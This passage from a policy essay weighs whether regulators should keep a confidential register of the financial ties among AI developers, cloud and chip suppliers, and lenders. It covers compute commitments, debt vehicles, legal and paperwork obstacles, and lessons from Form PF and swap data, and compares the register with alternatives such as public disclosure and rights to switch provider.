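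The lower figure is hard to check too. OpenAI reported revenue of $6.7 billion for the second quarter, or about $27 billion a year. To reach a rate of $50 billion a year by September, its monthly sales had to rise almost 90 per cent above that quarter's average. That is fast but not impossible, since Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47 per cent between the second and third quarters.

The difference matters to a supplier because it affects how easily the developer can pay. If a developer owed $45 billion for compute next year, the payments would take 64 per cent of its revenue if it earned $70 billion and 90 per cent if it earned $50 billion. Shares in Nvidia, Oracle and CoreWeave fell after the lower figure came out.

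A regulator could require audited accounts and a standard definition of revenue. The accounts would establish what a developer earned last year, but they would arrive months after the year ended, when its revenue might already have doubled. Quarterly figures are more current but usually unaudited, even for listed companies. Their main advantage over figures given privately to investors is that a company has to follow accounting standards and is legally liable for false statements.

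### Commitments that can't be added up

Anthropic's first public prospectus was 318 pages long but left the company's total commitments blank. Reporters calculated very different totals. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, and Kahn published their totals in the same magazine on the same day.

| Total | Where it comes from | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
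| At least $475 billion, or up to $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud purchases; the higher figure adds leases of chips |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of compute deals, plus an estimate for capacity from 2028 to 2031 |
| About $782 billion to $807 billion | Tom's Hardware | Every named deal with an amount: minimums, caps and estimates |
| $895.4 billion | Amended prospectus of 2 November, reported by Sean | The compute and infrastructure that Anthropic has signed for |
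| $276.2 billion | Same | Only the minimums owed to Google, Amazon and Microsoft |

An earlier, confidential version had given another figure, at least $518 billion over a decade, of which Anthropic would owe about 80 per cent whether or not it used the capacity. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against comparing such totals directly, because they rest on different terms.

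Anthropic's contracts with Google and Microsoft show why the information is hard to collect. If Anthropic spends less than its minimum with Google, it pays the difference. Its contract with Microsoft lets it cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was running late, so a delay at a company with which Anthropic has no contract could release Anthropic from part of its $44.9 billion commitment to Microsoft.

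Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is worth up to $120.5 billion, but from early 2027 either side can end it with 90 days' notice. At the full rate of about $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would then be committed to only about $9.3 billion at any time. The same clause makes Anthropic's supply less secure, because SpaceX could also withdraw its capacity with 90 days' notice. Three months of that capacity would cost almost as much as all the compute and infrastructure Anthropic paid for in the third quarter ($9.9 billion).

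A regulator could ask companies to sort their commitments into what they owe regardless of use, what they owe only if the supplier delivers, and what they could cancel, with the notice period, and then total each category separately. Lawyers would still disagree about how to classify some contracts. Several of Anthropic's let it leave if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it, and companies in a dispute will rarely agree on whether that has happened. The information also wouldn't show whether a developer that is free to leave has another supplier to move to.

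### Hidden borrowers and double pledges

Someone looking for Meta's debts would probably not search for Beignet Investor LLC, which issued $27.3 billion of debt, due in 2049, for Meta's Hyperion data centre (Wee, 2026, *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?*). Meta's rent will repay the debt, and Meta has also agreed to make a capped payment if the leases end and the property has lost too much value.

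Developers use similar vehicles for chips. In June, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described plans for a company that would borrow about $36 billion, buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. The chip designer Broadcom would support the value of the safer portions of the debt. At the time, nobody had confirmed that the deal had closed. If it went ahead as planned, a little-known company would owe the debt, and someone searching for Anthropic or Broadcom would find only a lease for the first and a form of guarantee for the second.

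Regulators already have a partial remedy in the global system they set up after the 2008 crisis, which gives each legal entity a 20-character code and can record its parent company. However, the system defines the parent as the company that includes the entity in its consolidated accounts. Companies often design these vehicles to stay out of the tenant's accounts, so the code for Beignet wouldn't lead to Meta. A regulator would still need to ask specifically for the names of the tenant and guarantor.

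It can also be hard to detect when the same chips have been pledged twice. An American lender that takes equipment as collateral normally files a public notice with a state office, under the borrower's name. If two financing vehicles each claim the same chips, a search under either name can show no conflict. The chip numbers that Belfield proposes would help, but only if someone compares the lists of pledged chips. Tricolor, an American company that sold cars on credit, collapsed in September 2025, and prosecutors later accused its executives of pledging the same car loans to several lenders. The lenders missed the alleged fraud even though every car has a unique number.

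### No common unit for compute

A regulator adding up a developer's sources of compute would find them measured in different ways. Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio covers 4.25 gigawatts. Nscale, a British neocloud, is to supply Anthropic with a particular model of Nvidia rack. Anthropic's prospectus lists most of its other contracts only as sums of money, and Tom's Hardware points out that the October version gave neither gigawatts nor the share of each type of chip.

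None of these units converts into another at a fixed rate. Suppose a one-gigawatt site uses chips that each need 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, and do 10¹⁵ calculations a second. It can power about 714,000 of them, which together do 7.1 × 10²⁰ calculations a second. With newer chips that each need 2 kilowatts and do 2.5 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second, the same site can power only 500,000, but they do 1.25 × 10²¹ calculations a second, 75 per cent more. Spending is also an unreliable measure of compute, because prices depend on the contract. Anthropic says that compute bought at short notice typically costs more per unit.

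The simplest solution is to collect the chip model, the number of chips, the hours they are available and the power they use, and let the regulator do the conversion. This works for machines already in use, but not for the $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity that Anthropic expects from Google and others between 2028 and 2031, some of which may run on chips whose designs aren't finished.

Even with a perfect unit for measuring compute, a regulator couldn't tell what would stop if a supplier failed. Anthropic runs its compute as a single pool for research, training and customers. Tom's Hardware calculated that at most 27 per cent of the company's compute bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. If Anthropic lost a fifth of its capacity, it might be able to protect its customers by postponing research. A regulator would have to ask separately what the company planned to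 postpone.

### Trade secrets

Commercial contracts often forbid both sides to disclose the terms, but they usually make an exception for disclosures that the law requires. Regulators can therefore avoid this obstacle by ordering disclosure instead of requesting it. The US Commerce Department met the obstacle in 2021, when it made a voluntary request and chipmakers withheld their customers' names.

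Once officials have the information, the law restricts what they can do with it. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's secrets without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property, so a government that promises confidentiality and then publishes the secret may owe compensation. The public can't easily get the data, because the Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential business information, and the Court read that exemption broadly in 2019.

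These rules make a confidential register quite feasible, but they limit what a regulator could publish from it. The usual compromise is to publish industry totals, but this works badly with so few companies. If only two chipmakers gave guarantees and a regulator published the combined amount, each could subtract its own and learn the other's. Statistical agencies avoid this by withholding any total that one or two companies dominate. In this industry, that could mean withholding many of the totals people most want to see.

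Companies that file contracts with the SEC can also redact details that they keep private and that wouldn't matter to investors. Nvidia filed its Ohio guarantee without the tenant's name, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center*. The tenant was already known because Kress had named OpenAI when she discussed the deal. If the guarantee had been smaller and the tenant less famous, readers might never have learned the name.

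### Authority to ask

No American agency has clear authority to demand regular reports from developers, suppliers and lenders together. The FTC comes closest, because section 6(b) lets it require annual reports as well as answers for a single study. In the 1970s it used this power to make about 450 large manufacturers report their sales and profits for each line of business. Many sued. A federal appeals court upheld the programme in 1978, but the FTC dropped it after collecting data for only four years (1974 to 1977). The FTC could probably win in court again but would need to stay committed through years of litigation.

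Other agencies would have a weaker legal claim to the information. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of courts deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law. That makes it riskier for the Commerce Department to argue that the Defense Production Act covers the finances of AI companies. A new law would remove the doubt, but it would have to cover more than the financial companies in the Warren–Blumenthal bill.

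### The ten-respondent rule

An agency with authority to request the information must still comply with the Paperwork Reduction Act. The Act applies when a federal agency puts identical questions to ten or more "persons", including companies, within 12 months. The agency must publish its questions and take comments for 60 days. It then submits the questions to the Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, and allows another 30 days for comments. The Office has up to 60 days to decide whether to approve them. The process often takes six to nine months, and an approval lasts at most three years. If an agency skips the process, companies can refuse to answer without penalty.

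Agencies can avoid all this by asking fewer than ten companies. The FTC sent its orders about AI partnerships to five companies, and its orders for studies of social media in 2020 and supply chains in 2021 to nine each. But nine is too few for a register. Anthropic and the eight compute partners that Tom's Hardware lists for it already make nine, so an order to OpenAI would be the tenth, and the agency would still need to ask lenders.

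Three details in the Act's regulations make the limit tighter than it looks:

- If an agency sends its questions to all or most of an industry, the regulations presume that they reach ten or more. The agency can rebut this by showing that the true number is lower, which may be possible for frontier developers because there are so few of them.
- A reporting duty in a general rule always counts as reaching ten or more, however few companies meet its threshold. A permanent register would almost certainly need such a rule.
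- Separately incorporated subsidiaries can count as separate persons if the agency can expect the parent to pass the questions on to them. A data-centre owner with a dozen special-purpose vehicles might use up the allowance on its own.

The Act covers only identical questions, so an agency could avoid it by tailoring its orders to each company. The answers would then be harder to compare, which would defeat much of the purpose of collecting them. In an emergency, the Office can quickly approve questions for up to 180 days, which is long enough for a snapshot. Agencies run by a commission, such as the FTC and the SEC, can also overrule the Office by majority vote. They have been less likely to do so since February 2025, when President Trump ordered independent agencies to accept closer White House supervision. Whether a register was approved would therefore depend partly on whether the president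 wanted one. Congress could also exempt the register from the Act.

### Companies and data centres abroad

A regulator can usually make an American company hand over documents the company controls, even those kept in another country. It has much less power over a foreign company with little business in the United States. Some countries also forbid companies to cooperate. France restricts the disclosure of commercial information for use in foreign proceedings, and China requires official approval before a company gives data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency.

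The regulator can often get the contract from the American company that signed it. Anthropic could report that it may pay Nscale up to $44.6 billion by 2033 and that it pays only for capacity that Nscale has delivered. But Anthropic may not know who lent Nscale the money for the chips, or under what conditions the lenders could seize them. An American regulator would need help from Britain to find that out.

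Regulators routinely share such information about banks, but they rely on decades of agreements and broadly similar definitions to do so. PYMNTS reports that in October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, offered to help align definitions and indicators for AI. The board's work dealt with how much financial firms depend on AI suppliers, so it would only be a starting point for tracing the suppliers' own debts.

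### Changing terms and scarce staff

Commitments can change so quickly that even a quarterly register would have been out of date for part of the year. Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October listed its minimum commitment to Google as $114.5 billion, and the amended version a week later listed it as $121.3 billion. By October, the SpaceX contract had grown from $1.25 billion a month in May to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery.

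Prompt reports of large new deals would help. Listed American companies must already disclose a major contract outside the ordinary course of business within four business days, though a cloud company can argue that selling compute is its ordinary business. Companies would also have to report amendments, or a contract could triple in value without a new report.

Regulators would need more staff to read more frequent reports. The FTC took a year to gather and publish its findings on just five companies. Reading these contracts takes knowledge of leasing law, project finance and chips, and the few people who have all three can earn far more from the companies they would oversee. Standard forms would reduce the work. A fee on the reporting companies could pay for specialists, as the EU's fees on critical technology suppliers do under DORA. But a higher budget wouldn't stop staff from leaving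 for the industry once they had learned how the contracts work.

### A list of weak points

A complete register would be valuable to people other than regulators. A saboteur could look up which supplier's failure would stop the most services, and a trader could find out which lender would lose the most if a developer failed.

Governments have lost control of this kind of information before. In January 2024 hackers broke into a US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency system that held chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weak points. The agency found no evidence that the hackers had taken the information but couldn't rule out that they had seen it. In April 2025 the OCC, a US bank regulator, disclosed that hackers had spent more than a year reading its officials' emails, some of which discussed banks' finances. Some large banks responded by sharing less with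 the OCC electronically. A leak from a register could likewise cause companies to lose trust in the regulator and answer its questions as narrowly as the law allowed.

The regulator could reduce the danger by collecting less. To trace debts, it doesn't need to know where a building's power cables run or who guards the servers. It could also keep financial and physical details at separate agencies and link them with codes. These steps would protect those details better than they would protect information about who depends on whom. The regulator most needs entries such as one showing that a single cloud company provides 80 per cent of a developer's compute, and an attacker could use that entry even without an address.

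Law firms, lenders and the companies themselves already hold much of this information, and the Ohio campus's location, size and chip supplier are public. A register would mostly gather existing secrets in one place.

### Technical, legal and political obstacles

| Obstacle | Kind | Who could do most about it |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional commitments | Technical | The regulator, with standard classes |
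| Special-purpose vehicles and double pledges | Technical, partly legal | The regulator, if it can question lenders and owners |
| No common unit for compute | Technical | The regulator, with chipmakers and cloud companies |
| Trade secrets | Legal | Congress, by setting rules for sharing and publication |
| Lack of authority | Legal and political | Congress |
| Paperwork Reduction Act | Legal, but political in practice | The White House or Congress |
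| Companies abroad | Legal and political | Foreign governments |
| Terms that change quickly | Technical | The regulator, with reports triggered by events |
| Scarce staff | Political, because it depends on budgets | Congress, or companies through a fee |
| Security of the register | Technical | The regulator, but only in part |

The technical obstacles would make a register less accurate, but they wouldn't prevent one. A regulator that knew only the names, amounts and exit terms of the 50 largest contracts would know more than any outsider does. The legal obstacles matter less for a first attempt than for a permanent register, because the FTC could send detailed orders to nine companies without new legislation or White House approval of the questions. The first obstacle in the United States is political. The FTC has not announced any such study since its January 2025 report, and the Commerce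 Department let its own reporting rules lapse after Trump revoked the order behind them.

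## Would regulators act better if they had it?

After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States created two large reporting systems to show regulators how financial firms depended on one another. One covers hedge funds and other private funds, and the other covers derivatives. Regulators have used the fund reports to investigate individual managers and to study a market crisis after it happened. There is no well-documented case of either system helping them prevent a crisis, although a prevented crisis would leave few traces.

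### What hedge-fund reports changed

Congress wanted Form PF, the confidential report on private funds, mainly to give the Financial Stability Oversight Council data on systemic risk. Managers with at least $150 million in private funds must file it, and the details they report include their funds' trading partners. The largest hedge-fund managers file every quarter. By May 2014 the SEC had data on 21,542 funds from 2,661 managers, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC using hedge fund data on 8 trillion in assets* (2014).

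The reports were hard to compare. Many hedge funds collect money through several "feeder" funds that pass it to one master fund, and managers could report these funds together or separately. *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers* (2026), a joint proposal by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, says this "obscured risk profiles". The two agencies adopted a stricter format in 2024, but in August 2026 they postponed it for the fourth time, to July 2027, according to the National Law Review's *SEC and CFTC Further Extend Compliance Date for 2024 Form PF Amendments* (2026). Managers therefore still use the old format, some 15 years after the agencies introduced the form.

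The best-documented decisions based on Form PF concern individual firms. SEC staff look for managers whose reported returns, borrowing or liquidity don't fit their stated strategy. This has sometimes led to examinations and enforcement investigations, according to the SEC's *Annual Staff Report Relating to the Use of Form PF Data*. That is useful, but Congress mainly wanted the data for another purpose.

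The main test of that purpose came in March 2020, when investors sold US government bonds (Treasuries) so fast that the Federal Reserve had to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth to calm the market. Many hedge funds had borrowed to buy Treasuries while selling futures on them, to profit from a small price difference called the basis. A fund in this "basis trade" may have to sell its bonds quickly if lenders demand more collateral.

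Form PF had recorded the build-up. *Sizing hedge funds' Treasury market activities and holdings* (Banegas, Monin and Petrasek, 2021) calculates from the form that large hedge funds' Treasury exposures doubled between early 2018 and February 2020, when positions that gain from rising prices reached $1.45 trillion. The paper was published 19 months after the sell-off. Large managers have 60 days after each quarter to file, so regulators should have had the figures up to December 2019 before the sell-off, but the February figures were not due until the end of May. There is no public sign that anyone acted on the earlier figures.

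Even afterwards, the data weren't enough to establish what had happened. In July 2020 the Office of Financial Research (2020) doubted that stress in the basis trade had made the market's problems worse, though it added that the Federal Reserve's purchases might have limited the damage. *Hedge Fund Treasury Trading and Funding Fragility* (Watugala and co-authors, 2021) relied mainly on Form PF and found that funds in the basis trade had cut their Treasury exposures the most. But hedge funds were only some of the sellers. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research organisation, concluded that policymakers lacked the trading and ownership data to determine where the selling had come from.

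Regulators did take some action after the crisis. Besides the Office of Financial Research's daily reports on short-term loans, the SEC adopted a rule in 2023 to send more Treasury trades through clearing houses, which guarantee both sides of a trade, but later delayed it by a year. It is unclear how much Form PF contributed to these decisions, because the sell-off had already made the problem obvious.

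Meanwhile the basis trade grew again, reaching about $830 billion by September 2025, almost double its peak before the pandemic, according to Hedgeweek's *Fed paper highlights basis trade as key driver*. Regulators could see the risk growing for years and did not stop it, perhaps because the trade also makes Treasuries easier to buy and sell.

### What derivatives records changed

The second system is more like a register of ties, because it records individual contracts and the companies on both sides. A swap is a derivative in which two companies agree to exchange payments that depend on something such as an interest rate or a share price. The insurer AIG had used swaps to guarantee so much mortgage debt that the US government rescued it in 2008. Congress responded by requiring companies to report their swaps to trade repositories, central databases that regulators can search.

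The databases worked badly for years. JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion in 2012 on derivatives bought by a trader the press called the London Whale. In March 2013, Scott O'Malia, then a CFTC commissioner, said his staff could not find those trades in the repositories' data.

Part of the problem was that each repository had some freedom to decide what companies reported. The CFTC standardised its requirements in rules that took effect in 2022, and common product codes for the main types of swap followed in 2024. The CFTC and SEC's *Joint Request for Comment on Swap and Security-Based Swap Data Reporting* (2026) still questions whether the data are accurate, complete and on time. It attributes this partly to the complexity of the rules, which let the CFTC require up to 128 pieces of information about a swap.

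The SEC's part of the system also started too late for the collapse of Archegos, a case it was suited to. Archegos, which invested one family's fortune, used swaps with several banks to bet on the same few shares, and no bank could see its positions at the others. When it collapsed in March 2021, the banks lost more than $10 billion. Congress had ordered reporting of this type of swap in 2010, but companies didn't have to start reporting until November 2021. Archegos didn't file Form PF either, because firms that manage only one family's money are exempt.

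A register of AI ties would contain perhaps hundreds of large contracts, rather than the millions of swaps in these databases, so staff could read the important contracts and call the companies about errors. But swaps are fairly standard, whereas a cloud contract may have its own rules on delivery, cancellation and minimum payments. The experience with swaps suggests starting with a few fields that every company can complete in the same way, such as names, amounts, dates and exit terms.

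### What a warning could buy

Two failures of computing companies suggest what regulators could do with advance notice. UKCloud was a British cloud provider used by public bodies, and a court ordered its liquidation in October 2022. The British government's Cabinet Office provided £20 million to keep it running and agreed to cover some of the liquidator's costs and liabilities. By February 2023 the customers had moved and the services had closed, reportedly without unexpected disruption, according to *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?*

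Cyxtera, an American data-centre operator, entered court-supervised restructuring in June 2023. Its existing lenders committed up to $200 million to keep it operating, and the company said its platform ran without interruption. The lenders had good reason to pay, since a data centre full of customers is worth more than an empty one. The investment firm Brookfield agreed to buy the business that November for $775 million.

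Claudia Koon Ghee Wee, an independent researcher, uses these cases to define a "continuity-funding gap", the difference between the money needed to keep a service running, move it or close it safely and the money that can lawfully be used for this in time. The words "lawfully" and "in time" matter because a company may have cash that its lenders are entitled to seize, or may receive new money only after its customers have been harmed. When the software developer Builder.ai failed in 2025, for example, its lender had already seized most of its cash.

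Suppose a cloud provider costs £3 million a week to run and its customers need 16 weeks to move. It has £14 million in cash, but a lender can seize £8 million of that. If the customers stop paying, the provider needs £48 million and can use only £6 million, a gap of £42 million. If an early warning had given the customers ten weeks to prepare before the failure, and they then needed only six more weeks to move, the provider would need £18 million and the gap would be £12 million. The warning would have saved £30 million, minus what the customers spent on preparing.

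A warning can also cause a provider to fail, because some customers will leave at once if they learn it is in trouble, and it will lose their payments. A regulator with a confidential register could avoid this by asking all important customers to test their exit plans, without naming the provider it was worried about. It could also ask the lenders privately whether they would fund operations during a restructuring. If they refused, the government would have some time to decide whether the service was worth paying for.

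Wee points out that a transfer may require encryption keys, licences, staff and spare capacity as well as money. AI services are harder to move than ordinary data, because a customer that takes its records to another company's model may get different results. A hospital that used a model to help read X-rays would have to test the replacement first. The regulator would therefore need to know how long a move takes and where spare capacity exists, as well as who owes money to whom.

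Keeping a frontier developer's services running would cost much more. Anthropic paid $9.9 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If 27 per cent of that served customers, the highest estimate for the first half of the year, four months of service would cost about $3.6 billion, more than a hundred times what the Cabinet Office lent or paid to keep UKCloud running. Continued payments from customers could cover much or all of this if lenders and suppliers didn't take the money first. A government could pause research and training during a rescue, but only if the developer had already planned how to separate them from customer services.

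A regulator also has to prepare its response in advance. Mehta argues that AI governance has many tools for discovering risks and few for making sure that anyone acts on them. The warning system Mehta proposes for AI incidents assigns each kind of threat to a group of experts, who keep written plans for the first steps. Officials could plan for a failing supplier in the same way, by agreeing who would call the lenders, who would find replacement capacity and which services would get it first. Without such a plan, the regulator could use up the time it had gained deciding who was in charge.

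### The case against monitoring

One objection is that official attention implies a promise of rescue. Peter Wallison of the American Enterprise Institute made this argument about the Council's power to designate important financial companies. If the government says that a company's failure would endanger the economy, lenders may expect it to save the company. They then charge the company less interest, which lets it take more risk.

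This is a good reason not to publish a list of companies that are too important to fail. Inclusion in a confidential register with a reporting threshold based on contract size wouldn't imply that a company was too important to fail, since the register would also include healthy companies and unimportant ones. People also already had a reason to expect a rescue. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee financing for AI infrastructure. She soon withdrew the remark, and David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout for AI.

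Lee warns that the ties themselves could make developers and their suppliers "too entangled to fail". Britain paid to keep UKCloud running because public bodies depended on it, and would have faced the same choice with or without a register. The objection still holds in part, because officials who had seen a warning and done nothing would be easier to blame, which might make them more willing to spend public money. They could reduce that pressure by using the warning to make lenders and customers prepare.

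Critics also say that reporting costs too much for what it achieves. Peirce (2026) writes in *“PF” Stands for Please Fix* that Form PF produces a lot of data at great expense without giving a useful view of private funds. She is an SEC commissioner who has long heard such complaints from the industry, and the form's record in 2020 partly supports her. The costs of reporting may also favour large companies over small ones. The CFTC and SEC say that the more frequent reports can place a disproportionate burden on smaller managers.

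Their own figures suggest that a higher reporting threshold would reduce that burden. If the threshold for filing Form PF rose from $150 million to $1 billion, 43 per cent fewer managers would have to file, but the share of private-fund assets covered would fall only from 96 to 94 per cent. The ties between AI companies are probably also concentrated in a few large contracts, so a high threshold would spare most small companies without losing much coverage.

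The proposed cuts to what the remaining companies must report matter more. The agencies would stop asking large hedge-fund managers how much of the collateral received by their funds has been pledged again, and would no longer require a report within 72 hours when a fund can't meet a demand for collateral. Similar requirements would be among the most useful in a register of AI ties, because they could help regulators spot chips pledged twice or a neocloud running out of money. The agencies have also asked whether the form should collect different information about private credit, so regulators could learn more from the final version about the funds that lend to data centres.

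Too much information can make regulators less careful. In remarks published with the request on swap data, SEC chairman Paul Atkins said that extensive data collection could hinder understanding if regulators didn't design it well (SEC 2026). A regulator that relied on Form PF in early 2021 would have had detailed figures on hedge funds but none on Archegos. Officials who treated the form as a complete record of risky borrowing would have been more confident than someone who knew they had no data.

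The same could happen with AI. Suppose a register includes bank loans but omits private credit, and lending moves from banks to funds. The register would show debt falling even though total debt stayed the same. To guard against this, the regulator could publish an estimate of what the register leaves out, and compare it with the totals in company accounts. It should also investigate whenever a company fails because of a tie the register missed. These steps would reduce false confidence, but officials under pressure to say the system is safe may still ignore what they don't know.

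The state could also misuse a register of AI ties to put pressure on a developer. If officials knew that one cloud company provided 80 per cent of a developer's compute, they could threaten that company's government contracts until it pressed the developer to change a product or a public position. *The SEC and CFTC Pushed Amended Form PF Compliance* (2026) reports that hedge-fund managers have raised security objections to the strategy details that the 2024 version of Form PF would collect, though their concern is mainly about leaks.

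Congress could limit this danger by restricting how agencies use the data. The US Census Bureau may use companies' answers only for statistics, and other agencies can't use them to investigate the companies. A similar rule for the register would make companies more willing to answer honestly. But it would also prevent regulators from using the register to find misconduct at individual firms, the use for which Form PF has the best record. That would be acceptable if the register were meant to trace fragility, but a regulator looking for illegal control over developers would need a separate power to demand documents.

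Finally, investors may already be watching these risks. In February 2007 a group led by the US Treasury secretary, which included the heads of the main financial regulators, said that market discipline was the best way to limit systemic risk from private funds. Lenders and investors would protect themselves by refusing risky deals or charging more for them. A year later the US government's audit office found that market discipline was improving but might not be enough by itself, Hamilton (2008) reports.

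The auditors' main reason was that most large hedge funds borrowed from several brokers, so no single broker could see a fund's total debt. The report also said that some investors couldn't analyse the information they received, according to InvestmentNews' *GAO releases hedge fund report*. Bear Stearns, a large investment bank, collapsed weeks after the report came out. A company that lends to one of OpenAI's landlords is in a similar position to the brokers, because it can read its own contract but not OpenAI's promises to other landlords.

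Investors do react when they learn about such promises. Nvidia's shares fell on the July reports about its Ohio guarantee, but those reports gave a far higher figure than the one Nvidia signed. Better information would help the market price the risk, so this objection supports more public disclosure at least as much as it opposes a register. The objection also doesn't cover losses to people outside the contracts, such as patients whose hospital loses an AI service.

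### What governments could do instead

Governments could publish more information, limit banks' exposures, make it easier to switch providers or break up the cloud companies. Each would address part of the problem, and most would work better with at least some of the information a register would contain.

| Alternative | What it could improve | What it would leave | Would it still need a register? |
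|---|---|---|---|
| Wider public disclosure | Investors' and customers' knowledge | Terms that companies may keep secret | Yes, for confidential terms and the names of smaller parties |
| Limits on banks' exposures | Each bank's ability to survive a developer's failure | Lending by private credit funds, supplier investments | Yes, to find loans that depend on the same company |
| Rights to switch provider | Developers' and customers' bargaining power | Debts and guarantees, shortages of capacity | Only to check whether many customers could move at once |
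| Separating clouds from AI development | Conflicts of interest between suppliers and developers | Nvidia's guarantees, leases, purchase commitments | Less to detect control, but still to trace debts |

If all large developers published audited accounts, as Strauss and O'Reilly want, lenders and customers could judge for themselves how likely each developer was to fail. Regulators would also face less suspicion of misusing secret data. But companies would fight to keep prices and exit terms private, and publishing that a neocloud was about to lose its main customer could make its lenders and other customers rush to leave, which a confidential warning might avoid. Public accounts could replace the parts of a register that list total debts and revenue, but not the parts that show how a particular contract could fail.

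**Limits on banks' exposures.** Banks must already add together loans to borrowers that would probably fail together. Regulators could set a tighter cap on what a bank may lose if one AI developer fails, including its loans to the developer's landlords and suppliers. Suppose the cap is 10 per cent of core capital, and a bank with $100 billion of core capital lends $4 billion to each of three data centres with different tenants. Each loan is within the cap, but if all three tenants rent the capacity for the same developer, the bank's exposure to that developer is 12 per cent, and the bank may not know that it has broken the cap.

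A simpler rule would make banks hold more capital against every data-centre loan. Regulators could apply it without tracing ties, but it would treat a loan for a building rented by Microsoft the same as a loan for one rented by a start-up with little income. Either rule could also push more lending towards private credit funds, where American regulators see less of it. A cap on banks' loans to those funds would help, but regulators would need to know what the funds had financed.

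**Rights to switch provider.** The EU Data Act already requires cloud providers to remove obstacles to switching and to help customers move. Since September 2025, customers have been able to start switching with at most two months' notice, though they may still owe a charge for ending a contract early. Asad Ramzanali proposes similar rules for the United States in *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (Issues in Science and Technology). Cloud companies would have to transfer data promptly and free of charge, and use open standards so that different clouds can exchange data.

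Switching rights would have made it easier for OpenAI to leave Azure in its early years, after it had spent well over a year moving there. They would do less for a developer that needs a whole data centre's worth of chips, because another company must have those chips available. A customer can use its right to switch without a register, but it can't see whether its backup plan conflicts with other customers' plans. If five banks each plan to move to a second cloud that has room for only two of them, each plan could work alone, but three banks would be left without capacity if all five moved at once. To discover this, a regulator would need only the register's information on spare capacity and planned replacements.

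**Separating clouds from AI development.** Ramzanali's most far-reaching proposal would make Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell their cloud businesses, so that the same company could not both rent out computing infrastructure and develop the AI models that run on it. Issues in Science and Technology cites earlier American laws that separated railways from coal mines and banks from other businesses. A separate cloud company would have no models of its own to favour, so it would have less reason to copy a developer's work or delay the developer's chips.

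A cloud provider separated from its AI business could still own shares in a developer unless the law banned that too, and it would still be the developer's supplier. The law wouldn't affect Nvidia's guarantees or the leases that lenders rely on. Separation would add contracts to the register, because Google's AI business would have to sign them for compute that it now gets inside the company.

A milder version would leave the companies intact but require their clouds to treat all customers alike. Ramzanali would ban discounts for promising to spend a certain amount, which would remove one reason for developers to sign such large purchase commitments. To enforce the ban, a regulator would have to compare the prices and terms each cloud offers different developers. It would need many of the same contracts that a register would collect, and would have to read them more closely.
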